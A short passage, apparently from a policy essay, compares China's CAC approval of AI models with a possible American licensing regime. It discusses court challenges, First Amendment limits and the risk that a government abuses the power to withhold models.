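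An American agency could hardly refuse approval based on unwritten criteria, since the developer could challenge the refusal in court. Much of what the CAC screens for is political speech that the First Amendment protects, so an American license could not include the part of China's system that officials have found easiest to test. The speed of China's system also depends on a freedom from legal challenge that American regulators do not have.

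Opponents of licensing can fairly cite China as a warning of what a government may do with the power to hold back a model. A statute limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would reduce that danger, as would a right to go to court, but neither would fully shield the agency from a president's influence.
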